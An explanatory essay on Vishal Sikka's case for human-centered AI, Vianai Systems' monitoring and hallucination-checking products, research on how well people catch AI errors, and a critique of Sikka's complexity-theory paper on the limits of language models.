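# Vishal Sikka's human-centered AI and the products of Vianai Systems

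## Vishal Sikka and the case for AI that amplifies people

Vishal Sikka is a computer scientist and software executive who founded Vianai Systems, a company in Palo Alto, California, that builds AI software for large businesses. He argues for human-centered AI, by which he means AI that helps people see, decide or do more and leaves judgment to them, rather than doing the job without them. He calls this amplification. He has held this view since at least 2015, when excitement about AI centered on image recognition, and he kept it when chatbots arrived.

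### Career and company

Two founders of AI, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, shaped Sikka's thinking. While still at school in India, Sikka wrote to Minsky at MIT and got a letter back, as he told Menon (2023) in an interview for the American Bazaar, and he later took Minsky's classes. Sikka uses Minsky's definition of AI as the science of getting machines to do what would count as intelligent if people did it. McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", headed Sikka's qualifying committee at Stanford and gave him a harder standard, that a machine should understand "the reality behind the appearance". A program can meet Minsky's standard by doing a task in any way, but to meet McCarthy's it must grasp the underlying causes. Much of Sikka's criticism of present AI amounts to saying that it does tasks without this understanding.

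According to *Vishal Sikka*, a profile by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Sikka's 1997 doctorate dealt with building "specialist" AI techniques into general-purpose reasoning. In such a system, a program that works by explicit logical steps hands parts of a problem to narrow expert programs. He later led products and technology at the German business software company SAP, including HANA, a database that holds its data in a computer's working memory. From 2014 to 2017 he was chief executive of Infosys, the Indian IT services company.

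OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory, and its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) lists Infosys among the funders and Sikka among the advisers. In Business Today's *What did he see?* (2026), Sikka put the Infosys gift at about $3 million. He wrote on his blog in December 2015 that he would support the venture only if it was open, since people trust a complex system when they understand it and can predict it. He also hoped for inventions that "amplify our humanity". Both ideas went into Vianai, the company he started four years later.

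Vianai Systems announced its launch in September 2019 with $50 million in funding (Vianai Systems, 2019). In June 2021 it announced another $140 million from SoftBank Vision Fund 2 and a group of individual investors, bringing the total to $190 million. Business Insider India's *Former Infosys CEO Vishal Sikka's company Vianai Systems raises $140 million* (2021) reports that SoftBank led the round, though the company's release does not use the word "led". Sikka told Fortune India in 2022 that the second round was $200 million, which is closer to the total for both rounds. The company launched its H+AI platform for managing machine learning models in 2022 and an assistant called hila in 2023. In June 2026 Sikka launched another company, Hang Ten Systems, as Business Today's *'It is time to ride this wave'* (2026) reported.

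### The terms

A language model is a system trained on text that produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. ChatGPT is the best-known product built this way. An agent is a language model set up to carry out a task in steps, often with tools such as a search engine and with little human intervention.

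A hallucination is a false or unfounded statement that a language model presents as fact, though Sikka's 2025 paper on the limits of language models uses the word more widely. In February 2026 Business Today quoted him as saying that generative AI is "inherently hallucinatory" because it picks likely tokens and is not deterministic. That explanation is incomplete. A model that always chooses the most likely token will generally give the same answer every time, but that answer can still be false, because a likely continuation is not necessarily a true one.

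Human-centered AI has a broader meaning at Stanford than at Vianai. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-Centered AI?* defines it as an approach that puts human needs, values and well-being first throughout the development and use of AI systems, and that favors collaboration between people and machines. This definition does not require a person to make the final decision, whereas Sikka's does, or nearly does, because it is about keeping human judgment in the process. Sikka sits on HAI's advisory council, and two of the institute's co-directors, John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, became advisers to Vianai. Because of these ties, their praise in Vianai's press releases is weak evidence that the company's approach works.

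### The argument

Sikka gave the fullest account of his reasoning in February 2018, between his time at Infosys and at Vianai, in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal. He conceded that he expected AI to do any work that someone can state precisely, however difficult or prestigious, and to do it far better than people can, within our lifetime or certainly our children's. He named radiology and legal work as skilled jobs where systems were already overtaking people. His examples of what machines did well came from his friend Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, who spoke of "one-second tasks" such as spotting a cat in a picture or an obstacle on the road.

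In Sikka's view, finding the problem remains a job for people. McCarthy used to say that articulating a problem is half of solving it, and Sikka called this half "the human frontier". He described innovation as seeing something that is not there, and he thought anyone could learn it. At Infosys he had put 150,000 people through training in design thinking, a method for working out what users need before building anything.

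In September 2019, during Vianai's first year, Sikka told Knowledge at Wharton that data scientists should build AI systems together with business people and subject experts, who know which problems are worth solving. In an email interview with Fortune India the same year, he described Vianai's work with Bank of New York Mellon to predict which transactions of certain types would fail. Someone had to recognize that these failures, which came to tens of billions of dollars a day, were worth predicting before that work could begin.

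In 2022 he told Fortune India that machines were also nowhere close to common sense or to making sense of exceptions, and he gave two reasons. The first was that a child learns language by acting in the world and getting a response, which the language models of the day did not do. The second was that data are only a footprint. A shop's records show that a customer looked at a product and left, but not why. He illustrated what was missing with the discovery of an unseen star. Astronomers saw one star's path wobble and concluded from the laws of physics that a second star must be pulling on it. He said no AI system could make that kind of inference.

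He concludes from these premises that AI should augment people's decisions. In 2018 he wanted AI behind "every one of our decisions", fed by data and working in real time. In 2022 he said that the idea of AI replacing human judgment, or completely automating people out of business activities, was simply wrong.

Sikka has long complained that too few people can build or understand AI. In 2018 he cited research, sponsored by the Chinese internet company Tencent, that counted some 300,000 machine learning engineers worldwide when industry needed millions. In 2019 he added that only about 20,000 people could explain how particular algorithms work. In 2023 he told Menon that fewer than two million people could build an AI application and fewer than 100,000 could operate one. These are loose estimates of different things. His underlying point, that people rely on critical software whose failures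 nobody can explain, is more solid. In 2018 he contrasted such software with buildings, whose plans anyone can look up to find out why they failed. If only a few specialists understand the systems, AI amplifies those specialists and everyone else takes the results on trust. He accepted that deep neural networks are opaque by nature, but asked for tools that would at least let developers explore what their systems were doing.

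Sikka's premises support a division of labor in which people choose the problems and machines work through them, but not the conclusion that a person belongs in every decision. If machines will do whatever someone can state precisely, they will make some decisions on their own, such as approving a routine claim under fixed rules. Sikka partly conceded this in 2018 when discussing fraud detection. Depending on how much risk a company will tolerate, he said, a system can assist senior staff whose judgment prevails, or it can "just take over the task".

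The unseen star raises a similar difficulty. Working out the mass and orbit of a hidden body from a wobble is a well-posed physics problem, so by Sikka's first premise a machine should do it. The human part, if there is one, was wondering about the wobble in the first place. Later in the same 2022 interview, Sikka described a new Vianai product for customer engagement that runs large numbers of experiments on data to identify causes. Finding the causes behind the data is at least a step toward the reality behind the appearance, so the division of work between people and machines had begun to change inside his own company.

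### Two limits, tested

Sikka offered examples of what AI could not do, and two are definite enough to check.

The first dates from 2018, when he said that neither Google nor Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, could answer how tall the US president was when Barack Obama was born, although each could answer the three simpler questions inside it. Obama was born in August 1961, John F. Kennedy was president then, and Kennedy was about six feet one. The question was a good way to expose the limits of search engines. *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence Is Not Enough*, from Cyc, a company that builds AI on hand-written knowledge and logic, describes trying a version on Google with Donald Trump's birth date. Google returned millions of hits, but none seemed to contain the answer. The writer found it only after splitting the question in two.

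By late 2026, an ordinary AI assistant can answer the question easily. It can write out the date, then the president, then the height, using each answer to get the next, and it can look up any fact it lacks.

Researchers have nonetheless found that the weakness Sikka pointed to is real and persists inside the models. They call it the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of cases in which a model gets two steps right when asked one at a time, such as naming a book's author and then giving that author's birth year, but fails when asked directly for the birth year of the book's author. An earlier team had found the gap in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, and the 2025 paper found it again in newer models, including members of the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. Studies of the models' inner workings, summarized in *Why Knowing Both Hops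 Is Not Enough* (2026), suggest that a model often retrieves the middle item, in this example the author, correctly in its earlier layers but then fails to use it in its later layers. In a controlled experiment in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), a model could name the friend of each person in a held-out group and give that friend's birthday, but it failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend.

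So the limit remains only where a model has to combine facts without writing anything down, and the person asking the question no longer runs into it. Sikka deserves some credit for saying in 2018 that the missing piece was explicit reasoning, since writing out the steps is a kind of explicit reasoning. He had expected it to come from joining neural networks to symbolic systems like the one in his thesis, but it came mostly from getting the networks to write the steps as ordinary text. He had also called the height question an open research problem that he was working on himself, which is far from saying that only humans could ever solve it.

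A later example became outdated sooner. In 2023 he told Menon that a person can learn an invented word, "schwister", from one definition (a sister aged between 12 and 17) and immediately say whether they have one, while common types of AI might need many examples. This fairly described the classifiers that banks and carmakers used, but ChatGPT, which much of the interview was about, could already apply a made-up word from its definition.

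Sikka's other definite claim is a forecast about driving automation, which engineers grade on a scale that runs up to Level 5. A Level 4 car needs no human driver, but only within set areas or conditions. A Level 5 car can go anywhere a person could drive. In 2022 Sikka, who sat on BMW's supervisory board, expected Level 4 within the decade and said that Level 5 would not happen "even 50 years from now". He was right about Level 4, which arrived well before the decade ended. By 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars within areas it had chosen in several American cities. No carmaker had shown a Level 5 car by then. That is consistent with his forecast, but four years out of fifty can hardly confirm it, and a working Level 5 car would refute it. The height question was solved in much less time, which is a reason to put little weight on any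 forecast of this length about what machines will lack.

### If the limits go

Sikka tends to conflate two arguments for AI that amplifies people. If machines acquire common sense and learn to find problems as well as people do, whether the case for amplification survives depends on which argument it rests on.

One argument is that people are needed because AI is weak. Sikka mostly argued this way in 2022, saying that machines lack judgment, so people must supply it. This argument depends on the current state of the technology and stops being true as the technology improves. A stronger version is that people and machines together reach results "inaccessible to either one alone", as he put it in 2023. That may be true of a given task for years, but it is still an empirical claim, and it fails for any task where the person's corrections start to make the result worse.

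The other argument is that people should decide because the decision is theirs, regardless of how capable machines are. Sikka never sets it out in full, though much of what he says suggests it. In 2018 he wanted people to move from "making a living to making a life", and the following year he spoke of technology that lets people "be more". In its 2015 statement, OpenAI, which he advised, called for AI to be "an extension of individual human wills".

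The reinsurer Munich Re, a Vianai customer, worked with the company on an early warning system for its underwriters, the people who decide which risks an insurer takes on and at what price. The likelihood that a factory will burn down is a question of fact, and a machine may come to answer it better than any underwriter. But it is up to Munich Re to decide how much loss it is willing to carry, and a better forecast only informs that decision.

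This second argument is the stronger of the two, but it protects less of the human role than Sikka wants. Nobody at a bank has a personal claim to predict by hand which transactions will fail, so the argument gives no reason to keep a person in that step. It also lets people delegate the decisions that belong to them. Sikka's example of a Level 5 car shows this kind of delegation. The passenger sleeps while the car drives wherever the passenger wants to go. Sikka meant it as an example of automation out of reach, but the passenger has still chosen the destination, and Sikka himself said in 2018 that choosing the problem was the human part. The claim to decide is weaker still when other people bear the risk, because a driver who insists on steering when the machine is safer endangers everyone else on the road.

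Sikka's argument about ownership also depends on his complaint that so few people understand AI. An underwriter who cannot tell why the system has flagged a factory can approve or ignore the warning but cannot judge it, so the decision is the underwriter's in name only. Better models alone do not fix this. The underwriter needs software that shows the basis for its answer, and enough time and knowledge to disagree with it.

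## How Vianai's products were meant to keep people in control

In 2018, Sikka compared critical software with buildings, whose plans show why they failed. That comparison gives a standard for judging Vianai's products. The European Union was by then demanding explainable AI systems, and he told Knowledge at Wharton that some resistance in Silicon Valley surprised him. He also worried about tools that build machine learning models automatically. They made AI available to more people, which he wanted, but they could also make it more opaque.

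The comparison works better for accountability than for everyday use. Plans help investigators after a building collapses, but tenants rely on building codes and inspectors. An analyst reading an AI's answer has to decide whether to act on it, perhaps within minutes. A neural network also has nothing like a builder's plans, which let an engineer calculate whether a beam will hold. A developer can print every number inside a network and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

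### Approving, checking and monitoring

A company can keep people in control of an AI system by requiring their approval before it acts. It can also let them check the basis for an answer, for instance by opening the document it came from, or have them monitor how a model behaves over weeks or months and step in when something changes.

A company can have one of these controls without the others. A claims clerk who signs off 300 payments a day without seeing any reasons for them is approving them all without checking any. An engineer who monitors a fraud model may never look at individual transactions. If a firm lets a fraud system take over the task completely, which Sikka was willing to accept, monitoring may be the only control left.

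Vianai sold tools for monitoring first and for checking later. It mostly left approval to its customers.

### The H+AI platform and vianops

In April 2022 Vianai launched the H+AI platform, software for companies that run many machine learning models, such as one that predicts which of a bank's borrowers will default. The platform gave the data scientists who build the models, the engineers who put them into service and the risk auditors who examine them one place to work. Each model could have its own monitoring plan, before and after it went live. The plan could cover data quality (such as missing or garbled values), drift, the uncertainty of the model's predictions, bias against some groups, and explainability (which inputs pushed a prediction up or down). When a check found a problem, the company could retrain the model on newer data.

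Vianai also promised speed in the launch announcement. The only customer testimonial in it came from Schneider Electric, which had tried the platform on AI applications in remote oil pumps and praised how much faster the models ran on the same hardware. This speedup is useful but unrelated to human control.

Vianai sold the monitoring part under the name vianops. On the product's website in 2024, Vianai described how an engineer responds to an alert. The engineer looks for the cause by splitting the data into segments, and may find, for example, that only customers in one region have changed. The engineer then decides what to do, retrains the model if necessary, and compares the new version with the old one before switching over. Business users get charts and color-coded alerts.

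This design gives most of the control to the machine learning team. An underwriter or loan officer can see that an alert has turned red but depends on the engineers to explain what it means. The engineers can also be less involved, because the site offered automated workflows in which people set the rules in advance and the software applies them. One customer quoted on the site was pleased that the system could "automatically retrain models if needed".

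### A drift alert, worked through

A common measure of drift, though not necessarily the one a vianops customer would have chosen, is the population stability index, or PSI. It compares the data a model receives now with the data it was built on. An engineer divides a variable into bands, works out what share of cases falls in each band then and now, and adds up one term per band:

PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

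Suppose a lender built its model when half of its applicants had low incomes, and applicants have since become richer.

| Income band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.241 |

Whether 0.24 is a large shift depends on which threshold the lender uses. The documentation of a health data tool, clinops' *Monitor*, treats anything above 0.2 as significant drift. AI Analyst Lab's *Monitoring for Drift*, a set of course slides, sets the threshold for major drift at 0.25. So the same applicants set off an alert at one lender and count as only a minor change at another. The index also depends on how the bands are drawn. If the engineer merges the low and middle bands, it falls to about 0.196, below both thresholds, even though the applicants are the same.

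Even a correct PSI alert shows only that the applicants have changed, not that the predictions have become worse. The model may judge richer applicants just as well. To find out, the lender has to wait and see who repays. *Model Monitoring Drift Detection*, a technical guide, gives the example of crop forecasts, where the true yields are known only at harvest, months later. Until the outcomes are known, somebody has to decide what to do on incomplete evidence. Retraining at once is not always safe, because the shift may come from a passing marketing campaign or from a branch that has started entering monthly incomes as yearly ones. Control lies with the people who choose the bands and the threshold and decide whether to act on an alert.

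### From cited documents to database queries

With hila, Vianai (2023) moved from monitoring models to letting people check individual answers. The first version, launched in April 2023, was a chat assistant for investors. It answered questions using the financial statements and earnings call transcripts of companies in the S&P 500 and India's Nifty 50, and users could upload their own documents. Each answer came with its source, the passage it was based on and a confidence score. Sikka said users could verify the answers and presented hila as an example of human-centered conversational AI.

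Vianai also seems to have marketed these safeguards as a reason to check less. According to SiliconANGLE's *Vianai Systems brings generative AI to investors with 'hila' chat assistant* (2023), Vianai believed the sources and scores removed the need for analysts to confirm the key insights behind their decisions. This weakens the case that hila keeps people in control, because a citation makes checking quicker only if the analyst opens it.

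In September 2023 the company released veryLLM, a free open-source toolkit for developers. According to Vianai's *veryLLM Checks the Basis of Every Sentence in an LLM Output* (2023), the toolkit compares each sentence of a language model's answer with a body of text and sorts the sentences into categories based on the comparison. The first release used a subset of Wikipedia, because Vianai reasoned that most language models whose training data are public had learned from Wikipedia. Sikka called it "a small first step". That description is fair, because a match shows that Wikipedia supports a sentence, not that the model got the sentence from there. A sentence without a match may still be true, since some facts, such as a company's internal sales figures, will not be in Wikipedia.

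A source check is good at catching inventions, such as a merger that no document mentions or a profit figure that appears nowhere in the accounts. It is weaker when the information is real but the answer is wrong. Suppose an investor asks for third-quarter revenue and the assistant replies "Revenue was $4.1 billion", citing a page that gives that figure for the second quarter. A check that only looks for the figure will pass the reply. A check that also compares dates will catch the error only if the reply includes the quarter or the checker looks at the question. A source check also misses omissions, such as a reply that gives the original revenue figure without mentioning that the company later restated it, because the old figure still matches the old filing.

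Later versions of hila use company databases to answer questions. The language model translates a question into a query, usually in the database language SQL, and the database runs it. The database does the arithmetic, so the model doesn't need to make up a total, but errors can still occur in the translation. When Vianai (2024) launched a finance product with the software company Boomi, it gave a typical question: which customers had revenue below 1 million in 2023 but above 1 million in 2022? The correct query depends on whether revenue counts when the company sends the invoice or when the customer pays, whether returns are subtracted, and whether a customer with two account numbers counts as one customer or two. A query that gets any of these wrong will still run and return a list that looks as tidy as a correct one.

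Engineers at Microsoft (2026) described the same difficulties, including obscure column names and tables that a query must join correctly, when they wrote in May 2026 about a system they had built for this kind of translation. The system reached about 75% accuracy on tasks derived from LiveSQLBench, a public benchmark. This result does not measure the accuracy of hila, which is a different product, but it does mean that a claim of near-perfect accuracy on messy company data needs evidence.

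When Vianai (2025) made hila available through Google's Gemini Enterprise, its sample requests ranged from second-quarter gross margins to ways of cutting operating costs by 10% "without affecting revenue". A user can check the margins against the books, but no source check can verify that a cut will leave revenue unchanged, because that is a forecast.

The database versions also changed who does the checking. Boomi's chief executive, Steve Lucas, said at the 2024 launch that finance users would no longer need specialists, consultants or other intermediaries to run reports. This is amplification in Sikka's sense, because a finance manager can now do what used to take a database expert. But the expert was also the person most likely to notice a bad query. In February 2026, Sikka described a similar case in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Vishal Sikka* (2026). A home goods distributor, whose supplier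 had closed its factories in one country, ran simulations with Vianai's product and decided within days to leave that country. The customer told him that this would once have taken a year, and Sikka added that it would have involved heavy-duty consultants. People still approved the decision, but Sikka did not say how well they checked the simulations in those few days, which matters at least as much.

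### Zero tolerance and the error rate

From the start, Vianai advertised a "zero-tolerance approach" to hallucinations. By the time of its partnership with KPMG in India, described in CRN India's *KPMG in India and Vianai Systems Announce Alliance*, it was using "Zero Hallucination" as a trademark. Zero tolerance is a policy about what a company will accept, and errors can still occur under it. Measuring how often hila is wrong requires asking it a known set of questions and counting the wrong answers.

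Vianai wrote on its website in 2024 that benchmark testing had "Reduced 100% of hallucinations", that accuracy had improved by up to 96.42% and that additional services "took it to 100%". It also claimed a fourfold cut in cost and an improvement of up to 10,000 times, next to a passage about handling more than 200 billion inferences and a billion records a day. Vianai published these figures without describing how the tests were designed. To assess them, a reader would need to know what questions were asked and how many, who judged the answers, which system was the baseline, and how often hila declined to answer.

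Without these details, the meaning of 96.42% is unclear. If it is a relative improvement, the original system was right at most 51% of the time, because a higher starting accuracy would put the result above 100%. If it is the accuracy hila reached, the word "improved" is wrong. The claim of 100% is also hard to judge without knowing the number of questions. A system that makes no mistakes on 100 randomly chosen questions could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.3% would take about 1,000 questions with no errors.

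Refusals matter because a system can avoid every false statement by saying nothing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests whether a model can recall facts from memory and decline questions it can't answer, and its main index deducts points for wrong answers. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 44, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. A model that gets 67 of 100 questions right and has a 50% hallucination rate therefore gives 16 or 17 wrong answers, not 50. A very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate in September, 1%, so it declined nearly every question it could not answer.

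Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the index, well below its 67% accuracy, which suggests that it lost points by guessing. These results don't apply directly to hila, which works from supplied documents and databases and should do better than a model relying on memory. But Vianai's basic worry looks justified, since even the most accurate model sometimes seems to guess when it should decline to answer.

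### Whether reviewers catch the errors

All of this checking assumes that a person who can see the reasons behind an answer will notice when the answer is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption many times, and the results are discouraging for products that rely on it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, nearly all of which left the final decision to a person. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The outcome depended on which was better. In one set of experiments, people were better than the AI at identifying birds (81% against 73%), and together they reached 90%. In experiments with the same design, people were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews (55% against 73%), and together they reached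 69%, less than the AI alone. Sikka's own example of fraud detection looks more like the hotel reviews, since he said in 2018 that machines could already find fraud far better than people alone.

Those experiments mostly predate chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered only generative AI, using AI agents to find and code 420 papers. It found the same pattern, with people and AI together scoring 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. That figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few studies measure the AI alone, and results varied widely between studies.

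*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how the loss comes about. In its experiment, the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced correct advice. Even if the remaining overrides all produced the right answer, participants were right about 64% of the time, when they could have reached 75% by accepting all the advice. Richer interfaces made participants follow the advice more often without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

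In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied questions on which the model, GPT-5-mini, had low confidence, where a reviewer should be most useful. When people saw the model's two best answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. About two thirds of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 percentage points. On questions it had answered incorrectly, they improved by 5.3 points, too little to rule out chance.

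The participants in such studies are often paid volunteers with no stake in the answer, and an underwriter who knows the factory in question should do better. But expertise doesn't fully protect against misplaced trust. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed an AI agent's code was correct because it had passed its automated tests, and other research in which users took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

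The evidence on citations is more favorable to hila than that last finding suggests. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people handle wrong answers from AI. Sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking easier. Explanations on their own could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, and general warnings that the AI can make mistakes did little. Vianai's decision to show the source passage was therefore sound, and a better choice than a disclaimer.

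Another of hila's safeguards, in which several models reviewed each answer for errors, is harder to assess. It will catch some mistakes, but Xu and colleagues warn that an AI overseer may share the blind spots of the system it oversees. People also find agreement between models persuasive. In the question-answering contests of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), AI advice led human teams to abandon a correct answer only 1.7% of the time, but this rose above 10% when several AIs agreed on the same wrong answer.

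Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people and AI did better together when each took different subtasks, although they caution that this is a correlation. With a tool like hila, the database would do the arithmetic, and the finance manager would decide what counts as revenue before the query runs. Blanchard and colleagues point to another remedy, which is to tell people where the AI tends to fail. In one study, people who had such a description caught more errors. Vianai could give its users one only after measuring hila's errors by type of question, and a claim of 100% accuracy implies that there are no errors to describe.

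## Sikka's argument that language models cannot reliably check their own work

Vianai sold hila as a layer above language models that would catch their errors. In July 2025 Vishal Sikka and a co-author, Varin Sikka of Stanford University, published a theoretical case for needing such a layer. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that language models cannot correctly carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity, and cannot check whether another system has done so. Vianai had a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the paper cites the company's website among the "rigorous approaches" that might make up for the models' limits.

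### How many steps a model gets

The argument comes from computational complexity, the part of computer science that studies how much work a problem takes. Time complexity describes how the number of basic steps grows with the input size n. Finding the largest number in a list takes about n steps, while comparing every item with every other takes about n². Computer scientists write these as O(n) and O(n²), ignoring constant factors. The notation gives an upper bound on the number of steps. Proving that a problem needs n³ steps is usually much harder than showing that n³ steps are enough, because it requires ruling out every faster method.

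Most language models are transformers, neural networks that represent each token as a vector of d numbers. In a step called attention, the network compares each of the N tokens in its input with the others, which takes about N² comparisons of d operations each. Sikka and Sikka treat N²·d as the total number of operations the model can perform, whatever the prompt asks for. They reason that the model cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more.

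The paper's own measurement does not fit its formula. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, performed 109,243,372,873 operations on each 17-token prompt. With N = 17 and d = 3,072, N²·d is only 887,808, too low by a factor of about 123,000. The model's size predicts the count much better. It has 3.21 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which gives 2 × 3.21 billion × 17, or about 109.1 billion operations. The paper mentions this kind of cost but drops it because N is usually much larger than d, although in this example N is about 180 times smaller.

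The budget also leaves out the computation needed to generate the answer beyond its first token. The measured count matches a single pass through the model, which yields one token. Each further token requires another pass, at about 6.4 billion operations in this model if the software keeps its earlier results in memory. An answer of 10,000 tokens would use about 64 trillion operations, nearly 600 times the measured amount. A commenter called hwayne made this objection in yonkeltron's thread *Hallucination Stations* on the programming forum Lobsters. He or she compared the model to a computer processor, which does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle but can sort a long list by running for more cycles.

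### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 states that a language model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" when given a prompt of N tokens that contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is smaller than N. In the paper, hallucinations include both wrong answers and right answers that the model reached without carrying out the task correctly. A correct answer is therefore no evidence against the theorem unless someone also knows how the model reached it. The method can matter to a company, because one that happened to work may fail on the next question, but few people would call a correct answer a hallucination.

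The proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. If one time limit grows sufficiently faster than another, a computer can solve some yes-or-no problems within the larger limit but not within the smaller. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) explain in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that the usual proof of the theorem constructs such a problem. The construction simulates every machine that keeps to the smaller limit and gives the opposite answer on an input chosen for each machine.

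The theorem implies that some hard problems exist, but it gives no reason to think that multiplying matrices or planning a route is one of them. Each task would need its own proof that no faster method exists, but Sikka and Sikka do not provide one for either task.

Theorem 1 also fails for short prompts, even by the paper's own operation count. With 17 tokens, n is at most 16, so n³ is at most 4,096, far below the model's 887,808 operations. Since n is smaller than N, n³ can exceed N²·d only when the prompt has more than d tokens.

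### The three examples in numbers

The paper's first example is the task of listing every string of k tokens that can be formed from a set of n tokens. With two tokens and a length of 100, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings, too many for any computer to print. The authors mistakenly extend the claim to counting the strings, which needs only the formula nᵏ. Repeated squaring gives 2¹⁰⁰ in eight multiplications. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) had used almost the same example a year earlier in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, but applied it only to listing.

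The second example is matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. But a prompt that writes out both matrices contains 2n² numbers, so N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴. For n = 100, N is at least 20,000 tokens and N² is at least 400 million, while the task takes one million multiplications. The budget is therefore at least 400 times the number of multiplications needed, even without the factor of d. The operation count doesn't show that a model must fail at this task, though it may still make a mistake somewhere in a million multiplications.

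The paper's third example, agents checking each other's work, uses the traveling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Comparing every route through 20 cities means checking about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. The paper assumes that the checker uses no precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations. The Held–Karp method, from 1962, uses none of these and is still exact. For each set of cities and each possible last stop, it keeps only the shortest path, and it uses the results for smaller sets to work out those for larger ones. For n cities, this takes about n²·2ⁿ steps. That is 4 × 10⁸ steps for 20 cities, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. For 40 cities it is nearly 2 × 10¹⁵, so the problem does become hard, but at a much larger number of cities than with brute force.

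### Checking and solving

The paper's corollary is that language models cannot correctly verify the answers to some tasks. This is plausible for a model with a fixed number of steps. But the paper goes further and argues that one agent cannot in general check another's work on a task of cubic complexity, since checking would itself take at least n³ steps. It adds that verification is often harder than the task.

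Checking a proposed route in the salesperson problem cannot be much harder than finding the shortest one, because anyone who can find the shortest route can compare its length with that of the proposed route. For many other problems checking is far easier than solving, as hwayne also pointed out. Matrix multiplication is one example. To test whether C is the product of A and B, a checker can multiply a random list of zeros and ones by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same list. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, this takes about three million multiplications, against a billion for computing the product by the standard method. A wrong product passes one such test at most half the time, so it passes 20 independent tests less than once in a million.

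Checking an answer can also be easier than finding one for a transformer. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) includes a proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can check a proposed chain of deductions, because it can examine all the links at once. But Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer answering in one pass cannot in general decide whether two points in a network are connected. So a model may be able to confirm a path that it could not have found in one pass. Proofs like these show that suitable settings of the transformer exist, but training may not find them.

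The difficulty in the salesperson example is real. Adding up a route's length is easy, but confirming that no shorter route exists can take as much work as finding the best one. Many business questions are like this, such as whether a delivery plan is the cheapest possible.

### What writing out the steps changes

Sikka and Sikka expected readers to ask about reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. Their intuition, which they promised to analyze more fully, was that such models do not escape the limit, for two reasons. First, each step still has only the limited power of the basic operation, and the task may demand more than that in a single step. Second, the number of tokens a model may use for reasoning is far smaller than many tasks require.

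Merrill and Sabharwal had largely answered the first of these in 2023. They proved that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens before it answers, so it never has to do the whole task in one step. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the usual construction, in which the tokens serve as the machine's memory by recording its state and the contents of its tape. If the number of tokens may grow as a power of the input length, such as n² or n³, these transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Those problems include two of the Sikkas' examples, matrix multiplication and the Floyd–Warshall method for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network.

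The same research supports the Sikkas' conclusion about a single pass, but for a different reason. Llama does 109 billion operations on a short prompt, so it hardly lacks operations. The limit is its fixed number of layers, which lets it do many calculations in parallel but only a few that depend on one another. The compositionality gap, where models fail to combine two facts without writing anything down, is consistent with this explanation.

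Le and colleagues have since proved a hierarchy theorem for the number of steps a transformer writes. For any reasonable limit r(n) on the number of steps, with r(n) at least n, raising the limit to r(n)^(1+ε) lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before, however small ε is. So any such limit leaves some solvable problems out of reach. This is close to what Sikka and Sikka wanted to prove, but the limit is on how much the model writes, and it can be raised.

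Their second reason, the token allowance, is therefore the better one. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves thought running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would probably be intractable in practice. Floyd–Warshall takes 8,000 steps for a network of 20 points and a billion for 1,000 points. At one token per step, a model could write out the 8,000 steps, but a billion would be about a thousand times longer than the million-token inputs the Sikkas mention for leading models. Held–Karp on 20 cities would also be too long to write out, although a model that can run code could use a short program to carry out the algorithm.

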